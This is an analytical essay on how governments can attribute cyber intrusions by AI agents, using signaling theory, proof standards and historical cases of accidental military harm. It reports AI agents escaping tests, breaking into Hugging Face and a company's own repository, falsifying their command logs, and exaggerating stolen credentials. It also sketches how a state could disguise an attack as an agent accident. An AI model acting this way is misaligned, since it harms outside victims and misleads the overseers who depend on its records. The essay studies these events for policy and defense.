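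An AI model's written reasoning is a new kind of evidence, because human intruders seldom record their thinking as they act. But that reasoning can omit or misstate what led to the model's action. The explanation of the agents' motive in the Hugging Face case also changed as people examined more material. In late July, the accepted explanation was that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Both explanations point to an accident, but a foreign government that had relayed the first would have had to correct it.

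An agent's notes may exaggerate the damage. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A government that relied on such notes could wrongly conclude that its secrets had been stolen.

Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none had times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the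 attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that an inquiry into intention may depend on information that "may simply not exist" when a system acts autonomously. He proposes that the law instead consider effects, causation and what a state could reasonably have foreseen. That approach could help settle responsibility months later, but in the first week the affected state also needs to know whether to expect another intrusion. Intention matters to that question because a hostile government may well try again, while a company that has found its mistake has reason to stop.

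### What only intelligence services can know

If A's government ordered the attack on B's hospital, the most direct evidence would be the order itself. Neither the hospital nor the developer is likely to have it. B's intelligence service might get it through an intercepted message, an informant or access to the attackers' network. The service may also have years of files connecting a hacking group to a ministry or military unit.

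An authentic order to attack would nearly settle the question. Proving an accident is harder, because if B's intelligence service finds no order, it may simply have missed one. B's best evidence would probably be signs of surprise, such as officials in A asking each other what had happened after B complained. Smaller states with little access to A's communications would have to rely on an ally for such evidence, and the ally may refuse to let them publish it. B's ministers may therefore be convinced by evidence that they cannot show to their own parliament, let alone to A.

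### Four explanations for the same intrusion

Suppose an agent copied patient records from a hospital in B, and B has traced it to a commercial model on a company's servers in A. The table compares four explanations. A false flag is an operation that the attacker disguises as somebody else's. Here, the attacker would be a third state that wants B to blame A.

| Evidence | Accident | Misuse by a customer | State operation by A | False flag by a third state |
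|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from the company's servers, common tools, high speed | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Choice of the hospital | Related to the agent's task, or chance | Money or a grudge | Intelligence value | Likely to turn B against A |
| Account | The company's own, or an ordinary customer's | A paying customer's, or a stolen key | A front company's, or a stolen key | One that points to A |
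| Instructions | A different task | The hospital, perhaps with a cover story | The hospital, perhaps with a cover story | The hospital, perhaps with a cover story |
| Human approval of the break-in | None, or careless | At important steps | At important steps | At important steps |
| Use of the records | None, or only for the task | Sale or extortion | Quiet transfer to analysts | Possibly a leak that implicates A |
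| Intelligence | No order; perhaps surprise in A | Contacts among criminals | An order or payment in A | An order or payment in the third state |

The first row shows what B is likely to have on the first day, and it is identical for all four explanations. The account and the approvals distinguish an accident from the other three explanations fairly well, but B needs the company's help to see them. B would probably need intelligence to distinguish an operation by A from a false flag, since a third state can buy access to A's models like any other customer.

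State A could also disguise an attack as an accident. Its intelligence service might give an agent an innocent research task, make sure it could reach the hospital's network, and wait for it to break in. The instructions would look the same as in a real accident, and investigators would find no approval of the break-in. Faking all the other activity around a real test would be harder. OpenAI, for example, had launched tens of thousands of agents on the same set of security tasks, and their records show the circumstances of the attack on Hugging Face.

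B should also consider how common each kind of event is. METR has documented 44 incidents in which large developers' agents escaped from tests, falsified results or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, and few of these cases resemble a break-in at a foreign hospital. Still, accidents are now common enough for B to take the possibility seriously, though deliberate misuse is probably more common.

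### How sure a government has to be

International law sets no single standard of proof for blaming a state for a cyber operation. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, describe four standards that scholars have found in the practice of international courts and tribunals. From weakest to strongest, they are:

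- prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it;
- a preponderance of evidence, which outweighs the evidence on the other side;
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes the claim highly probable;
- proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves no room for rational doubt.

Under the prevailing view, a state needs more proof the more severe its intended response. B could ask A for an explanation based on a few traffic records, but it would need far more evidence before taking a countermeasure.

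The two teams disagree about what standard applies outside a courtroom. The European lawyers hold that international law prescribes no specific standard, and that a state which acts on a wrong attribution may itself break the law. The Chinese lawyers want a minimum threshold but concede that it may be impossible to define clearly. Governments have been no more precise. The Czech Republic asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty", Estonia asks for a reasonable level but not an absolute one, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard, but none of them gives a percentage.

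A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that an indication that an operation originated in a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute the operation to that state. Some scholars would require the state where the operation originated to prove its innocence, because it has better access to the facts. This would help a state harmed by an AI agent, since the best evidence is usually abroad. But Chen and colleagues find no basis for it in current law, so the affected state generally has to produce the evidence itself.

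### How long attribution takes

Recent cases give some idea of how long an investigation takes, but there are too few to establish a typical time. Anthropic took ten days after detecting GTG-1002 to map the campaign, and about two months to publish its findings. It was examining its own customers' accounts, which no victim could have done.

On July 17, three days before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI contacted the platform as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert followed on July 19, and OpenAI made its agents' role public on July 21. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counts the ten days from July 11, the first day of the attack's most intense phase.

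OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an outage on July 4 led the company to discover that its agents had compromised an internal software repository. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but within two days the agents had found another way to communicate.

Establishing the motive took longer than finding the origin. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. They had the developer's cooperation and over a thousand transcripts, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. An affected state on poor terms with the home state could expect to wait longer.

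### Minutes or days

The Straits Times reports that security experts in a US–China dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. They could see the intrusion as preparation for a strike and fear losing the ability to respond if they waited. An article in War on the Rocks also lists processing speeds too fast for human supervision among the possible causes of unintended nuclear escalation.

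Civilian attacks are also getting faster. In one criminal case in Anthropic's 2026 report, attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Discovery of Autonomous AI Espionage Raises Legal and Regulatory Questions* (2025), lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler argue that attacks this fast make timely forensic assessment difficult.

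However, most of the known incidents left governments and companies days or weeks to work out what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face was over before the company announced it, and nobody in Australia had to make an urgent decision about the Medicare portal. Even when an intrusion is fast, the decision about blame can wait. B's hospital can disconnect its machines within minutes without knowing who sent the agent, and B's government can wait until it knows more before deciding whether to retaliate.

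This is a good argument for patience after civilian incidents, but it is much weaker for military networks, because none of the known break-ins by stray agents involved nuclear command systems. The false report about the Chinese ship came closer to a military crisis. With only minutes to decide, a government would have little beyond its own network records and what its intelligence services already knew. AI can speed up the analysis of those records, as it did at Hugging Face, but the instructions and approvals that might reveal an accident would still be in the other country.

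## How a government can show that it did not intend the harm

Suppose A's government has looked into the break-in at B's hospital and is satisfied that nobody on its side ordered it. It can tell B's government that the intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered the break-in would say much the same thing.

Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on November 15, 2026, with the United States and China in mind. According to The Straits Times, he thought an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction" in cases like the OpenAI hacks. A hotline would get A's message to B quickly, but B would still have to decide whether to believe it.

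### Cheap talk and costly signals

Researchers call a statement cheap talk when the speaker faces about the same consequences whether it is true or false. "We did not intend this" is cheap talk if a government faces no consequences for lying. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what a state wants. Signals get their meaning from convention, as a diplomatic note does, and a dishonest state can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are statements or acts that observers believe are tied to what a state really wants or can do, so they carry some inherent evidence. A's denial is a signal. If B's intelligence service overheard officials in A asking one another what had happened, their surprise would be an index, at least if they did not know B was listening.

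Later writers use "signal" more broadly, for almost anything a state does to be believed. A costly signal is an act that is less burdensome or more worthwhile for a state telling the truth than for one that is lying. Expense alone doesn't show that a state is honest. If the hospital's records were worth a billion dollars to A, a guilty A could easily afford a gesture of regret that cost ten million. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a signal's credibility depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, so an honest sender may lose nothing.

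The two standard ways of making a signal costly come from a 1997 article by the political scientist James Fearon, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes and extends. A state sinks costs when it bears them up front, whatever happens next, for example by fortifying a disputed border. It ties its hands when it arranges to bear a cost later only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters would punish her for abandoning.

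Quek adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whether or not the state keeps its word, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A state bears reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a message more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high.

Quek explains these mechanisms mainly through threats, and other research on costly signals has the same emphasis. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected the legislators' judgements of a state's resolve, or willingness to fight, but the experiment did not test whether they would believe that an attack had been an accident.

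Yoder argues that states find it systematically harder to reassure others than to show resolve. A leader who sincerely threatens war in public loses nothing by it, because she doesn't intend to back down. But a state that wants to look harmless usually has to make itself more vulnerable, for instance by cutting its forces, so even honest states hold back. A rising power also has a reason to behave well now, whatever it plans to do once it is stronger. If state A opened its records after one incident, state B would therefore learn little about A's plans for the next decade. B also can't tell how far A's goodwill extends. A may be helpful after an incident at a hospital because it has no interests at stake there, but behave differently over a military network.

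A government's words alone can still have some effect. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can back down, stand firm, build arms, change its alliances or strike first. In the model, an adversary's plain diplomatic statements can change what the threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions, and the value of those statements is related to what the threatened state believed beforehand.

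### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. B has traced the intrusion to A, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A attacked deliberately and a 70 percent chance that it was an accident. B expects 90 percent of attackers and 95 percent of innocent governments to deny responsibility. It expects 5 percent of attackers and 70 percent of innocent governments to open the logs to inspection.

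The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary incidents, 300 attacks and 700 accidents. Each row of the table starts again from B's 30 percent.

| What A does | Attacks | Accidents | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a bare denial | 270 | 665 | 270 / 935, about 29% |
| Says nothing | 30 | 35 | 30 / 65, about 46% |
| Opens the logs | 15 | 490 | 15 / 505, about 3% |
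| Refuses inspection | 285 | 210 | 285 / 495, about 58% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Written out for a government that opens its logs, it gives:

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.015 / 0.505 ≈ 0.03

The denial lowers B's estimate by only one percentage point because guilty and innocent governments issue denials at nearly the same rate. An innocent government is 14 times as likely as an attacker to open its logs, so B learns far more from that decision than from the denial. The inspectors' findings could then raise or lower the estimate again.

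A bare denial is still better for A than silence, which would raise B's estimate to 46 percent. But B would need to know how A's government normally behaves before treating silence as a sign of guilt. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response. The Straits Times reports that this may take days or longer. If the Chinese government would say nothing for the first few days even when innocent, that silence is not evidence of an attack.

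Innocent governments that keep their logs secret, 210 of the 700 in this example, may have legitimate reasons, such as protecting a company's trade secrets. B still concludes that each of them is more likely to be guilty than not.

When innocent governments keep their logs secret, they also help attackers. If 90 percent of innocent governments opened their logs, B could be about 80 percent sure that a government which refused was an attacker. If only 20 percent did, B could be only 34 percent sure, barely more than at the start, so an attacker could refuse without attracting much more suspicion. Innocent governments therefore have good reason to decide and announce, before any incident, which records they would open.

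B's initial suspicion also matters. If B were an ally that saw a 2 percent chance of an attack, its estimate would rise to only about 6 percent after a refusal, which is one reason Australia could deal with OpenAI without suspecting Washington. A rival that began at 70 percent would still see a 14 percent chance of an attack after A opened its logs. If the target had been a military command network, that might be too high for B to stand down.

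### Reporting first and stopping the system

If A tells B about an intrusion that B has not noticed, A gives up the chance that nobody would ever find out. That chance can be considerable, as it was with the Medicare breach. A spy who reported their own undetected access to a hospital network would lose the access, any further data and probably the method. An unprompted report from A's government is therefore good evidence that the government did not direct the intrusion. A report from the company is better evidence about the company than about the government.

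An innocent A that reports the event faces blame, possible claims for damages, and embarrassment over something that might have stayed hidden. The report does not show that the developer took reasonable care. It also establishes that the government knew by a certain date, so A can no longer claim ignorance after that.

An attacker could imitate early reporting by admitting to an operation that it had finished or that B was about to discover. It could also reveal a minor intrusion to distract B from a more valuable one. B should therefore ask what A still stood to lose when it made the report. OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Companies gave up almost nothing by disclosing breakouts that researchers had already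 found. The Medicare report was very late, but OpenAI did give something up by making it, because Australia had noticed nothing.

Early reporting is easier if the two governments already have a channel for it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, established under a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, as a model for such a channel between adversaries.

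Halting the system costs the developer money for as long as the system stays off, which makes it an instalment cost in Quek's terms. An attacker who halted the system would also lose the rest of its operation. If the developer stops an agent that is still copying files, B therefore has decent evidence that nobody at the company wants the intrusion to continue. A halt after the agent has copied everything is weak evidence, because an attacker would also stop at that point. A halt is also better evidence of what the company wants now than of what anyone ordered earlier.

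B can check whether the activity in its own networks has ended, but it can't tell from there whether the developer has switched the agent off or moved the work to another system. If someone in A could stop the agent within minutes of B's call, B will want to know why that person didn't stop it sooner. It may well be true that nobody was watching, but that weakens the claim that the developer took reasonable care.

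### Opening the records

The developer's logs are the best evidence that nobody chose the hospital and that the developer gave no such instruction. They are much weaker evidence that the government did not direct the break-in, because a customer that was a front for A's intelligence service might look like any other customer. If A's government ran the system itself, the relevant logs would belong to the government, which would be far less willing to show them.

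An innocent developer that hands over its logs reveals trade secrets and how its agent escaped its control, while a guilty one risks handing over proof of its intent. The guilty developer could reduce that risk by editing the logs or leaving some out, which would be easier in an incident with hundreds of agents. In the invented example, if attackers became good enough at doctoring logs that 35 percent of them were willing to let inspectors see them, B's estimate of the probability that the harm was deliberate would be 18 percent after an inspection instead of 3 percent.

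Developers can make later edits to their logs easier to detect by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs with an outside body each day. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file changes the code. The outside body cannot learn anything useful about the contents from it. This protects against changes a developer makes after learning of the incident, but not against entries that were false from the start. AI agents sometimes falsify their own records, as OpenAI's did, so even an honest developer could hand over a partly false log.

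Unlike someone who only reads files that A has selected, outside investigators can ask for a missing file, question the engineers separately and find out whether managers ignored a warning. Their findings are therefore the best available evidence of whether reasonable care was taken. They may also correct a mistaken account that the developer gave in good faith. An investigation takes up A's staff time, exposes its secrets and removes its control over the conclusions, and this loss of control is particularly damaging for an attacker.

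OpenAI opened its records to Wijk and colleagues, who came from American organisations. A foreign government would want to choose at least one investigator itself. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a related understanding in 2015 on commercial cyber theft, which provided for help with investigations, as Yang and Zhang recall in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* (an article in Chinese on preventing an AI world war). Security firms then recorded far fewer attacks by groups traceable to China, although analysts point out that the decline had begun before the agreement.

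A could fake openness by choosing friendly investigators, limiting their questions or giving them too little time. B should be wary if the investigators need A's permission to publish, or if they cannot list what A declined to show them. An inquiry by the company or agency under suspicion is even weaker evidence. AND Magazine's *Part 2* quotes the passenger-rights lawyer Erin Applebaum, who called self-investigation in an unrelated US aviation case "a recipe for shortcuts."

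### Official statements, punishment and payment

A minister or head of government can state publicly that no government body ordered the break-in or knew about it, two claims that company records can hardly support. In theory, the statement is credible because it puts the official's career at risk only if it is false.

Yoder gives reasons to doubt that the penalty would be large. Voters tend to punish leaders more for concessions than for toughness, and a hawkish public may not mind if its leader misleads a rival. He cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. Allies might react more strongly, since they rely on A's word themselves, but only if A needs them and they could find support elsewhere.

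It also matters who makes the statement. An intelligence service can hide an operation from the foreign minister, who then sincerely passes on a false assurance, so B learns more from an official who would have had to approve such an operation. A detailed denial is also more convincing because it is easier to disprove. A single leaked document could disprove a statement that no government body had used the company's agents that month, while "We had no part in this" is hard to disprove. An honest A may get a detail wrong in the first days and then look as if it had lied, but it can reduce that risk by saying what it has not yet checked.

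A government that punishes or restrains the developer shows that it does not approve of what happened, though it also concedes that somebody failed to take care. This can be expensive for an innocent state, especially when the developer is one of its leading companies. According to The Straits Times, Washington and Beijing are wary of measures that could slow their own technological development. But a guilty government could fine a company that had followed its orders and later compensate it through contracts.

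A restriction is harder to fake if it takes away the means of a further attack. For example, a government could bar the company from running similar agents with internet access and let outsiders check that it complies. This option is less useful when the government itself ran the system. The government could dismiss its own officials, but B could rarely confirm that they had lost their jobs, or that this was the reason.

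Payment is the weakest evidence of intent among these signals. The hospital's losses might come to a few million dollars, and an intelligence service could consider that a modest price for the medical records of B's ministers. Paying mainly shows that A accepts some responsibility for the consequences, and a guilty A may be glad to pay to close the matter. A better arrangement would use what Quek calls reducible costs. A could place a deposit well above the value of the damage with a neutral bank, and get the excess back only after inspectors had seen the logs. An innocent government that meant to cooperate would then expect to lose much less than an attacker that meant to refuse inspection.

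A small or distant affected state may not receive any of these signals. Yoder points out that a state has a reason to reassure another only if the other could otherwise harm it. If B is too weak to retaliate, impose sanctions or turn A's allies against it, an innocent A may decide that opening its logs is not worth the trouble. A's refusal is then weaker evidence of guilt than it would be if B were powerful.

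### The accident as an alibi

If governments come to accept that AI systems sometimes attack foreign targets by themselves, deliberate attackers will use this as an excuse. Yang and Zhang warn that uncertainty about intent may provoke retaliation but may also give such attackers cover. The excuse is plausible because it is sometimes true. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and any government can now cite that case.

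B can refuse to accept the excuse without an inspection. This works against lazy attackers, but less well against a government that has staged the accident, because the logs would then contain no incriminating instruction.

A series of accidents is harder to explain as unintended than a single one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B initially sees only a 5 percent chance that A is staging accidents. Each new accident produces information that A's intelligence service would want, and B considers such an accident twice as likely if A is staging them than if it is not. After four such accidents, B's estimate would be about 46 percent. A government could probably use the alibi once or twice but would have trouble using it every year. Yang and Zhang also think that repeated dealings may encourage both sides to show restraint.

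B can also give A less reason to claim an accident falsely by insisting on consequences for real ones. If A has to pay, repair the fault and restrain the developer whether or not it meant any harm, convincing B that the harm was an accident protects A only from retaliation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution has proposed that the United States and China let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Under such an agreement, a government that said its system had attacked a power grid by itself would be admitting a breach. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the proposal.

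Even with all of this, a single well-prepared operation against a state with few investigators could still pass for an accident. But if B therefore rejected every claim of accident, it would risk retaliating against governments that had not ordered any attack, and A would have no reason to open its records.

### Secrets, negligence and unsupervised companies

Developers will object that inspection exposes trade secrets, and governments will object that it exposes weaknesses. Both are right, because a rival's inspectors could learn how a developer builds its agents and how to make one escape. In Yoder's account, risks of this sort keep honest states from signaling goodwill.

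The parties can limit the damage from an inspection by restricting it to a few questions. B needs to know who held the account, what the instructions were, whether anyone approved the break-in and where the data went. It doesn't need the model itself or the company's research plans. A neutral team could read the full records and report only those answers. B would then have to trust the team, and each restriction makes it easier for a guilty government to pass the inspection. This may be acceptable for a hospital, but A might prefer to remain under suspicion rather than allow inspection of a military system.

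The company's lawyers are likely to raise a different concern, that admitting an accident may also mean admitting negligence. The government is usually better off if B suspects carelessness rather than an attack, because carelessness leads to claims for money and an attack may lead to retaliation. The company may disagree, because it would pay the damages, while its government would face most of the diplomatic consequences of silence.

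Legal protection for those who report can bring the two interests closer together. According to IBTimes UK, a US government task force on AI discussed in November how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal repercussions. A US law from 2015 already protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, but it was due to lapse in early December 2026 after a temporary extension. A US law can limit liability in American courts but not in those of the affected state. A and B could agree that a statement made to prevent escalation is not an admission of fault, and decide later whether anyone was negligent.

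Finally, a government cannot honestly vouch for a company it does not supervise. The US task force has discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, but IBTimes UK notes that the administration has not announced any mandatory reporting. If the US government asked a developer about an incident, it would therefore have little means of checking the reply. Even an honest reply can be wrong, as OpenAI's would have been on July 17, before the company had detected its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. A government that repeated that reply to a foreign victim would have given a false assurance.

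A can avoid this by vouching only for what it knows. It can speak for its own agencies and let the company answer in its own name for its instructions and records. It can then tell B which of the company's statements it has verified. An ally would probably accept that division. A rival may not believe that the company and the government are separate, particularly if the developer also works for A's armed forces. B would then want A's agencies to open their own files, which few governments would do for a rival.

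## How earlier claims of accident between states were received

Governments had to explain unintended harm to each other long before AI agents existed. Between 1988 and 2022, the United States, Iran and India each told another country that a bombing, a missile launch or the destruction of an airliner had been a mistake. In two less clear-cut cases, the United States and China blamed each other for a mid-air collision in 2001, and Russia denied any involvement in the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017.

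### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Shortly before midnight on May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Three Chinese journalists died. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, puts the number of injured at 27, but the US envoy who later went to Beijing said 20.

American officials apologised the next day, in public and in a letter to China's foreign minister. The Chinese government did not publicise the apologies until May 11, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until May 14. (A call on the Beijing-Washington hotline also went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.) By then, crowds had attacked the missions of the United States and other NATO countries in several Chinese cities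 and trapped the US ambassador in his embassy for days. China suspended three sets of talks with Washington, including high-level military contacts. It demanded an apology with an official explanation, a thorough investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment for those responsible.

In mid-June, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering took the American findings to Beijing, along with maps, satellite photographs and officials who had worked on the investigation. His presentation, published as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), explains in unusual detail how the mistake happened. The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency and had its street address but not its coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the location by assuming that buildings on parallel streets had matching numbers. The numbers did not match, and he picked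 a building about 300 metres from the right one.

Military and intelligence databases should have flagged the building as an embassy, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The list of sites that NATO must not hit contained the same error because it was not independent of those databases. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was the wrong building. He tried to raise his doubts with working-level contacts, but after missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up, his doubts never reached a senior commander.

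China rejected this explanation. State television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal, The Independent reported. To accept the American account, Beijing would have had to believe that the world's best-equipped military had made a series of elementary mistakes, based on evidence from the government it suspected. Pickering conceded that the embassy's address was in the phone book and that many American diplomats must have visited the building. Dumbaugh notes that this was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign. China had opposed the war from the start, so Chinese newspapers could offer their readers a motive for a deliberate attack.

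The United States admitted that it had been careless in bombing the Chinese embassy but denied that it had done so on purpose. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told Congress in July 1999 that "we could have avoided this accident knowing what we now know", according to *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999). In April 2000, after a review, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. China rejected the results of this review too, and again demanded that the United States punish those responsible.

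The two governments agreed on compensation much sooner. In August 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling it a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid acknowledging legal liability. Beijing was still calling the American explanation "unconvincing" at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pays Victims in Embassy Bombing* (1999). In December, the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, subject to approval by Congress, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that protesters had done to American missions. The countries had also signed a trade deal in November that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization, though China never publicly accepted the American explanation.

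### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of March 9, 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near the city of Mian Channu. It damaged some property but hurt nobody. Pakistan's military described the incident to the press the next day. India said nothing in public until March 11, when its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

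The delay is hard to justify. A retired Indian air vice marshal thought the head of the air force would have known about the misfire within five minutes, according to APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*. APLN points out that officials could have confirmed the misfire at once in a short statement, though they may have wanted to clarify the facts before committing themselves. Bloomberg News's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said India never used the hotline between the two armies. Its air force concentrated on shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches.

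Kimball contrasts the delay with a 2005 agreement under which the two countries give each other at least 72 hours' notice of missile tests. But that agreement covers only ballistic missiles, and states cannot give advance notice of an accident.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Neither government has confirmed this. Pakistan's military was restrained in public. Its spokesman said the missile was certainly unarmed and left India to explain it, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024). But the national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, called for an investigation into whether the launch was inadvertent "or something more intentional", as Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately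 inform about accidental missile launch* reports.

On March 12, Pakistan put seven questions and requests to India. It asked, among other things, how the missile came to turn towards Pakistan, whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance and why India had waited so long to speak. It also told India's envoy that an internal inquiry was not enough, because the missile had landed in Pakistan. In *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for a joint inquiry.

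India held its own inquiry and on August 23 dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Kadidal (2022), in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, reports that the inquiry attributed the accident to human error, so the official cause had changed since March. The next day, Pakistan rejected the findings and repeated its demand. In *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022), its foreign ministry accused India of hiding systemic failures behind "individual human error". Khalid Kidwai, who used to run Pakistan's nuclear planning body, went further in September and said the launch "was no accident". The Express Tribune's opinion piece *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* quotes his argument that nobody could have launched such a missile without high-level political clearance.

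A more specific account of the cause emerged only because one of the dismissed officers sued. In March 2024, the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box and that its inquiry had examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023) reports that a government lawyer had conceded in the same case in 2023 that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war". These statements would have answered some of Pakistan's questions in 2022, but India made them only later, to defend a dismissal.

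There is no public record of any payment to Pakistan. The $2.9 million cited in some accounts is India's own loss. No agreement on cruise missiles followed either. The Stimson Center suggests that India's government saw a new agreement as a concession to Pakistan's criticism, and could treat the misfire as an isolated event.

### Two airliners

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The Pentagon first announced that the ship had shot down an Iranian fighter, but within hours it admitted that the aircraft was an airliner. President Reagan expressed regret the same day but called the ship's action a proper defensive one.

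The United States quickly admitted shooting down the airliner, but got details wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship. In August, the Pentagon published the Navy's own investigation, in which data recorded by the *Vincennes* showed the airliner inside the corridor and climbing. The investigators thought crew members under stress had misread their instruments. No officer lost his post over the attack, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command, which caused lasting anger in Iran.

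Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate and took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. They settled in February 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for everyone else. It called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning a favour and not a legal obligation. Iran had accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the attack. Some historians think its leaders read the attack as a sign that the United States was ready to enter the war against them. If so, their disbelief that it was an accident contributed to peace, but only because Iran was already exhausted after eight years of fighting.

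Early on January 8, 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, many of them citizens or residents of Canada. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian officials blamed the crash on a technical fault and dismissed reports of a missile. On January 9, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence indicated an Iranian missile had hit the plane and that the attack might well have been unintentional.

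Iran admitted on January 11 that its forces had shot the plane down by mistake. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force then said he had told his superiors on the day of the crash. So part of the Iranian state knew the truth while aviation officials were denying it. Those officials may have believed what they said, but from then on foreign governments had good reason to doubt anything Tehran told them about the flight.

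Investigators read out the flight recorders in France only after more than six months. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed an air defence unit that had failed to realign its radar after moving and had mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canada and Ukraine dismissed the report as inadequate. Canadian bodies reached different conclusions about intent. In May, an Ontario court ruled that the downing was intentional, in a case Iran did not defend. In June, a Canadian government team concluded that it had no evidence of premeditation, but accused Iranian authorities of recklessness and incompetence.

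Iran offered $150,000 for each victim, and Ukraine objected that Iran could not set the sum without negotiations. An Iranian military court sentenced ten people in 2023. That July, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

### A letter with two meanings

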